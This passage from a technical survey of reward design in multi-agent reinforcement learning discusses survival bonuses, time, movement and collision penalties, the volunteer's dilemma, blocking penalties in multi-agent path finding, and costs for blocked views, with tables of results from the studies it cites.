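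A designer might measure the group result W by how few agents the predator catches. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues compared their learned policy with a simple scripted one in which each fish turned away from the predator and ignored the other fish. The scripted fish survived longer in their tests, and the researchers suspected that the learners had become stuck in a Nash equilibrium.

Hahn, Phan and colleagues tested this idea the following year in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms*. They put ten fish in the original arena, gave some the learned flocking policy and the rest the scripted fleeing policy, and measured the average survival time in steps for every mix. The table gives seven of the eleven mixes.

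| Fish fleeing | Fish flocking | Survival of fleeing fish | Survival of flocking fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 517 |
| 1 | 9 | 415 | 561 |
| 2 | 8 | 476 | 590 |
| 3 | 7 | 530 | 611 |
| 6 | 4 | 642 | 614 |
| 7 | 3 | 619 | 610 |
| 10 | 0 | 183 | – |

A flock of ten is an equilibrium because a fish that leaves by itself survives for 415 steps instead of 517. Every fish survives longer when six flee and four flock, but the fish cannot reach that mix by leaving one at a time. The first to leave loses about 100 steps while those that stay gain 44, and the fish that leave survive longer than 517 steps only if at least three go. Seven fleeing and three flocking is a second equilibrium, in which every fish also survives longer than in the full flock.

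A new fish immediately replaced each captured one, so the survival times also give the predator's catch rate. The predator caught a fish about every 52 steps when all ten flocked, every 63 steps with the six-to-four mix and every 18 steps when all ten fled. Flocking was therefore much better for the group than fleeing, but some mixes were better still. The training method could not have found these mixes, because it copied one policy to all the fish. Fish with separate policies, or with index numbers in their observations, could at least have divided into two types.

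The result also depends on the size of the arena. In an arena twice as wide and twice as long, ten fleeing fish survived longer than ten flocking fish. A designer who tested only in the smaller arena would conclude that flocking protects the group, while one who tested only in the larger arena would conclude the opposite.

In the full flock, a fish that leaves bears the extra risk. Hahn and colleagues describe this as a kind of social pressure, because a large swarm puts the fish outside it in more danger and so pushes them to join. Within the swarm, stragglers bear the risk at any moment. When the predator approached, the swarm moved off and left a few fish behind, and the predator caught one that had become separated.

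Over longer periods, members of a group may take turns at the edge. In *Dynamics and risk sharing in groups of selfish individuals*, Monter, Heuthe and colleagues (2023) trained 100 agents with a reward that rose as their domain of danger shrank and fell when they came too close to a neighbour. The experiment shows what happens inside a herd when each member competes for a safe place. It does not show that a plain survival reward creates herds, because the reward depended directly on neighbours and the simulation had no predator.

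The agents formed a compact, rotating group. At any moment, those at the edge had larger domains than those in the middle, but agents kept moving between the two. Averaged over more than about 500 steps, their domains were almost the same size. An agent in the centre could not keep its place, because its domain also changed whenever its neighbours moved. In earlier models of selfish herds, the animals had usually stopped moving once they were packed together. Zhou and colleagues found that agents aiming for a domain larger than the minimum kept moving, while those aiming for a very small one stayed still. In Monter and colleagues' simulation, the penalty for coming too close may have had a similar effect by leaving the agents room to move.

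Sharing the risk equally does not reduce the total. On the 100-metre path, the five animals could take turns on the outside, and each would still face an average risk of 20%. Monter and colleagues, however, limited every domain to a radius of ten body widths. If attacks from further away always fail, agents that bunch together reduce the total area from which a predator can strike, which lowers the risk to the whole group. Whether herding reduces the group's risk or only redistributes it therefore depends partly on how far away the predator can find its prey. If it can spot a large herd from further away than a single animal, bunching together could even increase the group's risk.

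### A survival bonus in a team game

All of these agents were prey that could only flee. *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis by Ševčík (2026), tested a survival bonus on agents that could fight back. Two knights and two archers defend the bottom of a screen against zombies, some of which carry shields that only knights can break. A run ends when 900 steps have passed, all four agents have died, or a zombie gets through. Ševčík trained teams under seven reward schemes, five times each, and then trained them again with one rule changed so that archers could break shields too.

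| Scheme | Change to the reward for kills | Average run, in steps | With archers breaking shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Bonus on each step alive, larger when more teammates are alive; every survivor loses 2 points when a teammate dies | 701 | 573 |
| Shared reward | Half of each kill reward is split among the agents attacking at that moment | 609 | 668 |
| Coalition | Teammates near the killer split a bonus | 583 | 634 |
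| Baseline | None; each agent earns points for its own kills | 556 | 572 |
| Egalitarian | Penalty for unequal experience points; bonus when the agent with the fewest makes a kill | 553 | 552 |
| Zero-sum | Killer's bonus comes out of its teammates' rewards | 534 | 540 |
| Territorial | Bonus for kills in the agent's own half of the screen; penalty for leaving it | 432 | 525 |

Under the survival scheme, the knights formed a line at the front and the archers stayed well behind them, instead of all gathering in a herd. The archers and knights had different abilities, so standing close together was not necessarily safest. The tightest clusters appeared under the coalition scheme, which rewarded agents for being within 200 pixels of a teammate's kill.

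Under this bonus, each agent's reward depends on how many teammates are alive, and every agent is penalised when one dies, so the bonus is not a purely per-agent term. It gives each agent a direct reason to protect the others, which the fish did not have. The comparison also favours the survival scheme, because the score is the length of the run and only this scheme rewards agents for each step they stay alive.

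Once archers could break shields (last column), the survival scheme lost its lead and did no better than the baseline, although its reward had not changed. Its formation had kept the knights alive, but the team no longer depended on them as heavily.

The thesis is weak evidence about survival rewards in general. It covers one game, four agents and one learning algorithm. Every scheme used the same training settings, and Ševčík acknowledges that some might have done better with their own settings. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. For instance, the baseline and zero-sum teams were 22 steps apart, while the zero-sum results had a standard deviation of 81. The survival scheme's result dropped by much more than this, but the drop shows only that the scheme's advantage depended on that rule of the game.

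### The predator's part in the result

One objection to the predator experiments is that the grouping comes from the predator's design, not from the reward. This is largely true of the 2019 fish study. Hahn and colleagues say they built an environment to favour flocking, and they limit their conclusion to cases where a flock brings some benefit, such as distracting the predator.

Studies of simulated evolution have found similar results. *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (2012) reports that prey evolve to swarm when a predator becomes confused by many moving targets. *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack* (2013) also tests a style of attack that selects against swarming. The prey's interest in surviving is the same under both kinds of predator, so whether it favours swarming or keeping apart depends on how the predator attacks.

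Ivanov and Palamas (2022), in *Collective Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*, conclude that prey will form groups simply because each is less likely to be the target in a larger group. In their experiment, nearby prey could also distract the predator, since it switched to whichever prey had most recently come into view. The prey learned to find food and avoid collisions as well, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the survival reward.

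Li and colleagues' experiment best answers the objection because they did not program their learning predators to become confused. The predators seem to have developed something like confusion on their own. In one example, a predator slowed down and gave up the chase when its target joined a flock. Predators also often drove into the middle of a group to scatter it, then chased the isolated prey.

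The boundary mechanism weakens the objection further, because prey fleeing from several predators can meet on the same line even if being together does not protect them. A designer therefore cannot tell from spacing and alignment whether a flock keeps its members safe, and would have to compare how often predators catch prey inside and outside it.

However, neither Li and colleagues' results nor the boundary mechanism implies that the survival reward is enough to cause grouping. Prey trained on the same reward without predators did not group, and the boundary depends on where the predators are and on the shape of the arena. The survival reward gives agents a reason to avoid danger, and the environment determines whether avoiding it brings them together. If the danger were an explosion that hit everyone within ten metres, agents would learn to spread out under the same reward of +1 per step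 and −1,000 for dying.

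## Movement, time and collision penalties

To get agents to arrive quickly, efficiently and safely, designers often penalize each time step, move and collision. Time and movement penalties are easy to confuse, since a penalty for every move is a time penalty if waiting is penalized equally. The table shows what each penalty tends to do.

| Penalty | Lone agent | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Time (each step until the task is done) | Takes the shortest route | Agents take the same short routes and meet at the narrow points |
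| Movement (distance or effort) | Makes a trip only if it earns more than it costs | Each agent gains by letting another do the moving |
| Collision | Keeps clear of obstacles, or stops moving altogether | One agent learns to yield to another, or all of them hold back |

The ratio of the collision penalty to the time penalty determines how long an agent will wait to avoid a collision. In *NormGym* (2026), a simulation that tests whether agents can pick up unstated norms, an agent loses 0.1 per step and 5 for a collision. Ignoring discounting, it should be willing to wait up to 50 steps to avoid a certain collision and 5 steps to avoid a 10% risk of one. This works well if the agent is waiting for something that will pass, but if two agents are waiting for each other, both have the same reason to keep waiting.

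### Time penalties and shortest routes

A time penalty was enough to produce a jam in small grid worlds. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave two agents −1 for every step and +50 for each target they reached. The pair's goal was to collect all the targets in as few steps as possible. Some agents were planners that computed a route from the rewards, and others were reinforcement learners. Each agent worked out its behaviour alone. The researchers then put two together, as a factory might do with robots from different suppliers.

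In one grid, five coins lay along a quarter circle, and one agent started equally far from the coins at the two ends. If it went for the lower coin, the second agent, which had started closer to that coin, got there first. The same thing happened at every later coin, so the first agent chased the second around the grid without collecting anything. In the researchers' example, the run took 20 steps and the second agent collected all five coins.

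The other grid had two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. Each agent's target was in the room where the other started, and both agents were the same distance from the door. Both took the shortest path, reached the doorway at the same moment and blocked each other. The researchers stopped these runs after 30 steps, when each agent had lost 30 points and neither had reached its target.

Altmann and colleagues use such cases to define emergence. Let F be true of any behaviour that meets a given specification, let πᵢ be agent i's policy and let π be the joint policy of the group. The group has an emergent property if

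F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

where ∧ means "and". As written, this also covers a group that meets the specification although one of its members does not. The researchers then narrow the term to cases where the group violates the designer's overall specification while every member meets its own. The doorway fits this narrower definition. Each agent's policy is the best one for an agent alone in the building, but together the two policies fail.

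Altmann and colleagues trace the gap to two approximations. The designer has to split the group's specification into individual ones, and the trained policies then meet those only approximately. Emergence in the narrower sense comes from the split, so training each agent better on its own specification will not remove it. But whether a failure counts as emergent depends on how the designer writes the individual specifications. If each agent's specification had included getting through the door while another agent came the other way, both agents would have failed it, and the jam would have been an ordinary fault.

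The researchers repaired both problems by changing either the rewards or what the agents observed:

- **Chasing, planners:** They made steps slightly cheaper towards the upper coin, which broke the tie between the two ends.
- **Chasing, learners:** They changed how an agent picks its nearest coin. If the other agent was in the way, the coin counted as further off.
- **Blocking, planners:** They made the cost of a step vary across the grid, so that the cheapest routes to the doorway had different lengths. The pair reached both targets in 16.8 steps on average.
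- **Blocking, learners:** They sent one agent to an extra target in a corner first. The pair then took 13 steps on average.

Before the repairs, both types of agent showed the unwanted behaviour in 15 of 20 random arrangements of 2 to 12 coins. The repairs reduced the average number of steps by at least four. But only six of ten training runs converged in the doorway task. Nine of ten converged in the coin task, and the researchers left the tenth out of the results.

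Each repair can also cause new problems. With uneven step penalties, a planner alone in the building would take the detour too. The detour might even make two agents that start at different distances from the door arrive together. The coin rule takes effect too late if the two agents' paths cross only just before the coin, and Altmann and colleagues say that chasing could then return. All four repairs also require the designer to have already seen the problem.

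These agents had not trained together, so they had no chance to learn to give way to each other. The study shows what can happen when a designer combines agents built separately. Agents that train together have a chance to learn to give way, but doing so still lowers the reward of the agent that yields.

### Movement penalties and the volunteer's dilemma

Suppose N robots are stuck at a doorway and any one of them can clear it by backing out. If one does, all N gain b, and the robot that moved receives a penalty c, smaller than b. A robot on its own would always back out, because b − c is positive. In a group, each robot gets more reward if another backs out, since it then gains b without the penalty. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced this game as a model of situations where everyone leaves a job to everyone else.

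To find the symmetric equilibrium, suppose that every robot follows the same policy and stays put with probability q. A robot that moves gets b − c for certain. A robot that stays gets b unless the other N − 1 robots all stay too, which happens with probability qᴺ⁻¹. In an equilibrium where robots choose at random, moving and staying must be equally good, since otherwise every robot would switch to the better one:

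b − c = b(1 − qᴺ⁻¹), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody moves if all N robots stay put, and the probability of this is

qᴺ = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If moving costs a tenth of what it gains for each robot, so that c/b = 0.1, the results are:

| Robots | Chance that a given robot moves | Chance that nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody moves rises towards c/b, which is 10% here. Each robot gets b − c on average, the same as it would get by always moving, so it gains nothing from having others who could do the job.

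The calculation assumes that the robots choose once, at the same time and without seeing one another's choices. It also assumes that they all have the same b and c and that every robot that moves incurs the cost, even if one would have been enough. The last assumption is not essential, because Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, proved that the chance of inaction still rises with group size when only one of the volunteers has to act. Sharing the cost can matter more. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) analyses a version in which the cost falls exponentially as more players volunteer. If the cost is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to get the job done.

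The result depends on the assumption that all robots follow the same policy. The game also has N equilibria in which one particular player moves, the rest stay put, and the job always gets done. Diekmann (1993) notes that players usually cannot reach these equilibria without coordination, but robots with separate policies or index numbers could learn one of them.

*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the formula predicts, but that groups with no volunteer became rarer, contrary to the formula. The researchers could explain this by adding random noise to the players' choices in their model. Learning agents also act partly at random while they explore, so the formula describes their incentives better than it predicts how often they will get stuck.

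Robots at a doorway also get another chance on the next step, and a time penalty then works against the movement penalty. Suppose that every robot loses p for each step the jam lasts. A robot that backs out now pays c. A robot that waits pays nothing if another moves, but if nobody does, it pays p and faces the same choice again, which costs it c on average. Moving and waiting are equally good when

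c = qᴺ⁻¹(p + c), so qᴺ⁻¹ = c/(c + p)

With c = 1 and p = 0.1, two robots stay stuck for about 5 steps on average, and ten robots for about 9. Raising p to 1 cuts both averages to less than one step, but also gives the robots a stronger reason to hurry to the door.

### Energy penalties in simulated crowds

Models of walking combine the time and movement penalties. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated pedestrians to save energy, which they calculated for each step as

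E = (e_s + e_w·v²)Δt

Here v is the walking speed and Δt is the length of the time step. The energy a person uses just to stay alive, e_s, acts as a time penalty, and e_w·v² acts as a movement penalty. Typical values of e_s and e_w per kilogram of body weight are 2.23 and 1.26. Walking too slowly prolongs the time penalty, while walking too fast makes the movement penalty too large. The speed that uses the least energy over a given distance is √(e_s/e_w), or about 1.33 metres per second, which is close to a normal walking pace.

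The energy formula describes human walking well, but agents trained to minimise this energy learned to stand still. The researchers scored each reward by the energy agents used plus an estimate for any remaining distance, so lower scores are better. In five crowd scenes, agents with the plain energy penalty scored between 450 and 463, while those with the researchers' main design scored between 58 and 111.

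A lone agent could make the same mistake for several reasons. An untrained agent that moves at random is penalised for moving but rarely reaches its goal, so it first learns to slow down. Discounting also reduces the value of finishing early, because the energy saved comes late in the run. Even without discounting, a short time limit can make standing still the better choice. Walking 10 metres at the most energy-efficient speed takes 7.5 seconds and uses 33.5 units of energy per kilogram. Standing still uses 2.23 units per kilogram each second, so it uses less energy whenever the run ends within 15 seconds.

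One fix penalizes agents at the end of a run for the energy they would need to walk the remaining distance in a straight line at the most energy-efficient speed. In a crowd, the rest of the way may take more energy than that, because agents have to brake and go around one another. Kwiatkowski and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent would then do best to walk part of the way and stop where the crowd gets dense. There it would also block everyone behind it. In a test with this penalty and no other reward for approaching or reaching the goal, agents moved slowly towards their goals, and the researchers concluded that they were exploiting the low final penalty.

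A different version bases the final penalty on the agent's own average speed towards the goal. The formula needs a minimum speed, because otherwise an agent that had walked away from its goal would receive a reward. The most effective fix was to reward speed towards the goal enough to make walking better than standing. This reward resembles potential-based shaping without the discount factor, and by design it changes which behaviour is best.

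Agents rewarded for keeping to a preferred speed may take a longer route at full speed when they should slow down. In the scene where 20 agents had to pass through a narrow opening, agents with this reward scored 277, compared with 95 for the main design. This may be because the reward penalises waiting in a queue.

### Collision penalties that stop agents moving

A collision penalty can also teach agents to stay where they are. Leite, Conceição and Grilo (2026), in *IMAGINE*, trained teams of simulated drones to explore a building and gave them a penalty of 3 points for each collision, an idea taken from single-agent work. A drone could earn at most 1 point per step by exploring, so a collision cancelled the reward from only three perfect steps, but the drones still learned not to move. An untrained drone explores badly and often bumps into things, so its early experience probably made moving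 look much worse than it was.

The researchers take this as a sign that rewards for groups need more care than rewards for single agents. A lone drone trained with the same penalty would have been a useful comparison, since a single agent can also learn to stand still when it loses points for most of its early moves.

Leite and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding the drones only for newly discovered area. If the drones were rewarded for the total area discovered so far, a drone that had stopped would keep receiving reward. But a drone rewarded only for new area receives nothing while it crosses an area the team has already mapped. In later tests, teams that shared more of their maps explored less. The researchers suspect that the drones avoided a central room their teammates had already explored, although they had to cross it to reach the rooms beyond.

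They also tried ending the run as soon as agents collided. They expected this to encourage more careful flying, but runs of fixed length gave results five times better. Ending a run on collision can create an incentive to crash if there is also a time penalty. Suppose a target is 20 steps away, and an agent loses 1 point per step and 10 for a collision. An agent that crashes on the first step loses 11 points, while one that completes the trip loses 20. Crashing therefore scores higher if the target is worth less than 9 points, and in a group it can also end another agent's run.

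A time penalty may have led a simulated robot arm to collide with obstacles in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026). The arm had to reach a target among pillars and lost points on every step. In early trials where a collision ended the run, the policy without the paper's extra safety term ended up with a 100% collision rate. The paper treats this as a failure to learn and does not test whether the time penalty caused it.

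### Agents that go and agents that yield

If agents keep moving, a collision penalty can lead one to go first and the other to give way. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a grid of 64 by 64 cells, either head-on or at right angles. The agents received a reward for reaching the far side, a small penalty for every step, and a large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side.

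Although the agents started in symmetric positions, in both set-ups one learned to go straight across while the other learned to step aside or wait. The agent that happened to find the goal reward first became the one that went straight.

An agent receives r_s for going straight without a crash, r_a for avoiding the other agent and r_d for a crash, where r_s > r_a > r_d. Each agent therefore does better by avoiding the other when the other goes straight, and by going straight when the other avoids it. This gives two equilibria, each with one agent that goes straight and one that avoids it. Reddi and Vinnicombe compare this to the hawk–dove game, which biologists use to model contests between aggressive and peaceful animals.

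The crossing is also a two-player volunteer's dilemma. The agent that yields gives up c = r_s − r_a to prevent a loss of b = r_s − r_d for each agent. With r_s = 10, r_a = 8 and r_d = −50, c/b is 2/60. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent randomly fails to yield with probability c/b, so the two would crash about once in 900 crossings. The trained agents avoided this because one of them always yielded.

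The pair crosses safely with little delay, but the same agent has to yield every time. The roles may also fail to carry over to new partners. If a designer trained two pairs separately and then put together the two agents that went straight, neither would have learned to yield.

Designers can influence which agent yields by choosing which one to penalize for a collision. *NormGym* penalizes only an agent that chose to move into the contested cell, not one that was standing still. Müller uses a similar rule, in which a robot loses 1 point for trying to enter an occupied cell or a cell that another robot is entering at the same time. Such rules penalize the agent at fault, but they also make standing still the only choice that can never lead to a collision penalty, so a parked robot has little reason to clear the way. *NormGym* limits this problem with its time penalty, and its simulation also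 pushes a stationary agent aside if another moves into its cell.

The robots in *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* each choose how much weight to give a partner's reward. When two collide, only the one that gives more weight to its partner's reward receives the penalty. A robot that chose its weight purely for its own benefit could therefore avoid penalties by being more selfish. To counter this, the researchers train the choice of weight on the sum of both robots' rewards.

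### Penalties for blocking others

Agents that have finished their own task can still delay the others. *PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) studied path finding, where each agent has to reach its own goal on a grid without collisions. An agent lost 0.3 points for a move, 0.5 for waiting away from its goal, 2 for a collision and nothing for standing on its goal. All agents received 20 points when they were all on their goals at the same time.

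Selfish agents in this task learned to go to their goals as fast as possible and stay there even when they blocked others, which kept everyone from earning the final bonus. Discounting helps explain why the bonus was not enough to make them move. With a discount factor of 0.95, 20 points due in 70 steps are worth about 0.55 now, while an agent that steps off its goal and back loses nearly 0.6 right away. The researchers also briefly tried giving joint rewards to agents that could see each other, but noticed no difference.

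Sartoretti and colleagues then added a penalty of 2 for staying on a goal while blocking another agent. An agent counts as blocking if removing it from the grid would shorten another's path by more than 10 steps. An agent therefore loses much less reward by stepping aside than by staying. They combined the penalty with demonstrations from a central planner and more crowded training maps, and leaving out any one of the three led to a worse policy. Even with all three, the agents began to struggle in small, cluttered grids once there were more than eight of them.

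*SCRIMP* (2023) uses the same 10-step threshold. In He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ALPHA*, the penalty is 1 point for each agent blocked. Penalties like these make an agent pay for an externality, but their exact rules can leave gaps:

- With a 10-step threshold, an agent that adds 10 steps to the paths of five others pays nothing, although it costs the group 50 steps.
- The *PRIMAL* penalty applies only to an agent standing on its goal. One that stops in a doorway on the way there pays just the usual 0.5 for waiting.
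- An agent whose goal lies in a busy corridor loses less by hanging back than by standing on the goal and blocking others. If several agents hang back, they may form a queue somewhere else.

These gaps follow from the rules and are not behaviour that the researchers observed.

In *PRIMAL*, the researchers penalized waiting more than moving to encourage exploration, and training converged poorly without the difference. As a side effect, an agent that has to wait two steps for its turn loses 1 point by standing still but only 0.6 by pacing back and forth, which takes up more room. During training, the researchers did not let agents return to the cell they had just left, because the policies otherwise tended to oscillate. He and colleagues penalize moving and waiting equally, at 0.3 per step, which removes the incentive to pace.

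A blocking penalty does not determine which of two identical agents should back out. In *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas*, two robots had to swap places through a narrow corridor. Robots trained with an updated version of *PRIMAL* averaged about 1.7 out of 2 goals, while robots that could take on different social roles reached both. The researchers infer that the *PRIMAL* robots solved the maps with passing places, 80% of the total, but reached only one goal on the rest. That would give an average of 1.8, so the robots must sometimes have failed on maps with passing places too.

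### Crowding without strong penalties

Groups can also jam when the penalties are too small to be the cause. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a single goal on grids of different sizes and densities. Each agent lost 0.005 points per step and earned 1 point at the goal. The agents learned from their own rewards without a central critic, though they shared one network that also received each agent's index. In small, sparse grids, every agent often reached the goal. As density rose, the share of runs in which every agent reached it fell towards zero on grids of every size.

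The time penalty is an unlikely cause. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, an agent could lose at most 0.1 points to it in total, compared with the 1 point it earned for reaching the goal. Yamaguchi instead blames the way each agent's environment changes as the others learn. The agents' prediction errors varied more as the grids became crowded, and at the highest densities noise dominated the learning updates. When Yamaguchi removed the index numbers, this instability disappeared and density no longer affected success, but the agents stopped coordinating in the small, sparse grids where they had previously done well.

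The success measure may exaggerate the effect of density because it counts a run as a failure if even one agent does not arrive. If each agent had a 95% chance of arriving, independently of the others, a group of 2 would succeed 90% of the time and a group of 32 would succeed 19%. Runs also ended once the group had earned 0.8 points per agent. A pair reaches that total only when both have arrived, but a group of 32 can reach it with several agents still on their way. If the tests used the same stopping rule, large groups would have scored worse whatever their agents had learned.

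## Costs for blocked views and crowding

The usual occlusion cost, δ·blockedᵢ, penalizes the agent whose view is blocked, while blocking penalties in path finding, such as the one in *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas*, apply to the agent in the way. A designer could use either rule for views, and the choice can determine how the whole group behaves.

### Ten rows of spectators

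Suppose ten rows of seats hold one spectator each. A view adds 10 points, and standing subtracts 1. Standing behind a seated row gives a better view, which adds another 2. Sitting behind a standing row gives no view. Each spectator affects only the row directly behind, and the front row is treated as if it had a seated row ahead of it.

| | Row in front sits | Row in front stands |
|---|---|---|
| **Spectator sits** | 10 | 0 |
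| **Spectator stands** | 10 + 2 − 1 = 11 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

If each spectator counts only their own view, standing earns more in both columns, whatever the others do, so everyone stands. The front row gets 11 and the other nine get 9 each, a total of 92. If they had all stayed seated, the total would have been 100.

Penalizing spectators whose view is blocked doesn't help, because it gives them another reason to stand. With a 5-point penalty, sitting behind a standing row would give −5 instead of 0. Once everyone stands, everyone can see, so nobody receives the penalty, and raising it to 500 points wouldn't change anyone's behaviour.

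Now suppose that each spectator also pays for the view they take from the row behind. Standing takes 10 points from a seated spectator, and 2 from a standing one, whose reward falls from 11 to 9. The reasoning starts at the front:

1. The front spectator gets 10 for sitting. Standing gives 11 minus the charge, which leaves 1 if the second row sits and 9 if it stands. Sitting is better either way.
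2. The second spectator therefore has a seated row in front and faces the same choice, so they sit too. The same applies to every row up to the ninth.
3. The tenth spectator has nobody behind them and pays no charge. They get 11 for standing and 10 for sitting, so they stand.

Nine spectators get 10 and the last gets 11, for a total of 101, the highest possible. A ban on standing would give only 100, because it would also stop the one person who can stand without harming anyone.

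The penalty has to cover small losses as well as large ones. Suppose a standing spectator loses 10 points if the person behind has no view, and nothing otherwise. The tenth spectator, who has no one behind, still stands. The ninth can then stand without penalty, because the tenth can still see, and gets at least 1 point more than by sitting. The eighth can then do the same, and so on toward the front until all ten are standing and the total is back to 92.

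One way to measure the full harm is to compare the others' rewards with and without the agent's action. Difference rewards use a more general form of this comparison. The path-finding penalty that He and colleagues use is similar, but it counts the blocked agents and ignores the length of their detours, so it could miss some of the harm, as the second charge on the spectators does.

### Charging the agent that cannot see

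Few experiments directly vary the penalty for a blocked view, and there seems to be no published test that moves the penalty from the blocked agent to the blocker and changes nothing else. The claim that which agent is penalized can decide the outcome therefore rests on the spectator example. The experiments do show that rewarding agents for seeing, or penalizing them for not seeing, can change a group's shape.

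Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, trained four drones to follow a fifth through obstacles without radio contact. Only the leader knew the route, and the followers could not tell which drone was the leader. Each follower had a laser scanner and at each step earned a reward equal to the share of its neighbours it could see. If it saw none, it lost points for being away from a height of 1 metre, which encouraged it to descend and find the others. Drones received no penalty for blocking another drone's view.

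The researchers also trained followers without these two terms:

| | With the view terms | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Success, no obstacles | 100% | 99% |
| Success, obstacles at least 5 m apart | 97% | 67% |
| Flock radius, no obstacles | 1.61 m | 2.29 m |
| Flock radius, obstacles at least 5 m apart | 1.47 m | 2.23 m |

The penalty for blocked views drew the flock together, although a designer might expect it to push agents apart. This is probably because a drone that strays is more likely to disappear behind an obstacle or leave the scanner's narrow vertical range. The closest pair stayed about 1.5 metres apart in both versions, as a separate penalty discouraged distances under 1.6 metres. Because the researchers removed the reward for seeing neighbours and the descent rule at the same time, the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the effect.

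Penalizing the blocked agent makes sense when the obstacle is not a learning agent. In *Proactive Multi-Camera Collaboration For 3D Human Pose Estimation*, Ci, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained moving cameras to reconstruct one person's pose in a simulated crowd. Pedestrians kept blocking the view, and no change to the cameras' rewards could make them move out of the way.

If the cameras share one reward for accuracy, a single blocked camera lowers the reward of all of them. Ci and colleagues instead rewarded each camera for its contribution. A camera's contribution is the change in the team's reward when it joins, averaged over every order in which the cameras could join and multiplied by the number of cameras. Suppose cameras A and B would earn 0.9 as a pair, either one would earn 0.3 with the blocked camera C, and all three together earn 0.6. A shared reward gives each camera 0.6. The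 contribution reward gives A and B 0.9 each and C nothing, so only the camera that needs to move loses reward.

With three cameras, the average error in the person's joint positions was 71.6 mm under the shared reward and 56.7 mm under the new method. The new method also trained the cameras to predict how people and other cameras would move, so its reward may not explain the whole improvement.

The cameras learned to spread out and rise above the crowd, while the drones had learned to bunch together. Both setups penalized the agent whose view was blocked, but the tasks differed. The drones needed to see one another, and the cameras needed to see a person in the middle of a crowd from several sides.

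### Costs that fall on both agents

A designer can penalize both agents when they lose sight of each other. In *Sensor to Pixels*, Koifman, Iceland and colleagues (2026) trained a swarm to gather in one place. Each agent could sense the direction of others within a fixed range, and it lost points for every neighbour that dropped out of range. When one agent wandered away from another that stayed still, both lost the same number of points. This penalty is for lost sight and not strictly for occlusion, because distance, rather than other agents, hid the neighbours.

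The researchers tried different penalties for each lost neighbour. With no penalty, the agents ignored broken links, and with a penalty of 1, they all stood still. With a penalty of 0.5 and training with 20 agents, swarms of 10 and 20 stayed connected and gathered in all 1,000 tests from moderately difficult starting positions.

The discount factor may help explain the standstill. Each agent lost 0.01 per step. With γ = 0.95, the discounted penalties for waiting forever add up to only 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2, a fifth of the larger penalty for losing one neighbour. The agents also shared a reward for drawing the swarm together, but an untrained agent that moves at random is likely to lose neighbours before it receives much of that reward.

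Yin, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms*, give drones an explicit cost for blocking one another's view of a moving target. The cost depends on the angle between two drones as seen from the target. If the angle is smaller than a set minimum θ_c, each drone's cost includes

(cos angle − cos θ_c)³

The penalty gives both drones the same reason to move apart, although only the one nearer the target can block the other's view. Penalizing both avoids working out which drone is at fault, but it penalizes a pair at equal distances from the target even if neither blocks the other's view.

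These drones plan their flights with an optimiser and do not learn from rewards. In the main simulated tests, all four drones had the target in view more than 99% of the time. Yin and colleagues also tested removing a second cost, whose role is to spread the drones evenly around the target. In dense woods, the drones without this cost tended to cluster behind the target, where they risked blocking one another's view. The researchers did not test removing only the mutual-occlusion cost, so its separate effect is unknown.

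### Penalising closeness as well as distance

Crowding usually affects both agents in a pair, since if A is too close to B, B is also too close to A. Brambati, Celani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together*, studied what such a cost does to a group moving on an endless plane. Each agent's cost depends on d, its average distance to its neighbours:

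L(d) = 1/d − 2/√d

The cost is lowest at d = 1, where it equals −1. It rises towards 0 as the neighbours get further away and grows without limit as they get closer. The agent's cost for each step is the change in L. Over a long path these changes would cancel, as in potential-based shaping, but this does not affect these agents, because they learn only from the cost of the next step.

Each agent chooses how strongly to turn towards its neighbours' average direction and how strongly towards their centre. Groups of 100 learned to stay together and fly in nearly the same direction. Their alignment was about 0.95, on a scale where 1 means all directions are identical and random directions give a value near 0.

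The researchers then replaced d with d + 1 in the formula, which puts the lowest cost at a distance of zero and removes the penalty for closeness. The agents still stayed together, but they mostly steered towards their neighbours' centre and had no common direction, so they formed a disordered swarm instead of a flock.

Even a weak penalty for closeness produced a flock. Agents still flocked when the researchers replaced d with d + z, for z up to about 0.6. At z = 0.6, an agent right on top of its neighbours receives a penalty only about 0.085 larger than at the best distance, while an agent infinitely far away receives a penalty larger by 1. A designer who adds a small penalty just to prevent collisions could therefore change how the whole group moves.

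Alignment emerges because steering towards nearby neighbours brings an agent closer to them, while flying parallel to them keeps the distance about the same. However, the agents could only align with their neighbours, approach them, or combine the two. If they had been able to turn away, they might have avoided crowding without forming a flock.

The one exception was at distances of less than one step, where the agents learned to steer towards each other because they would fly past and end up further apart.

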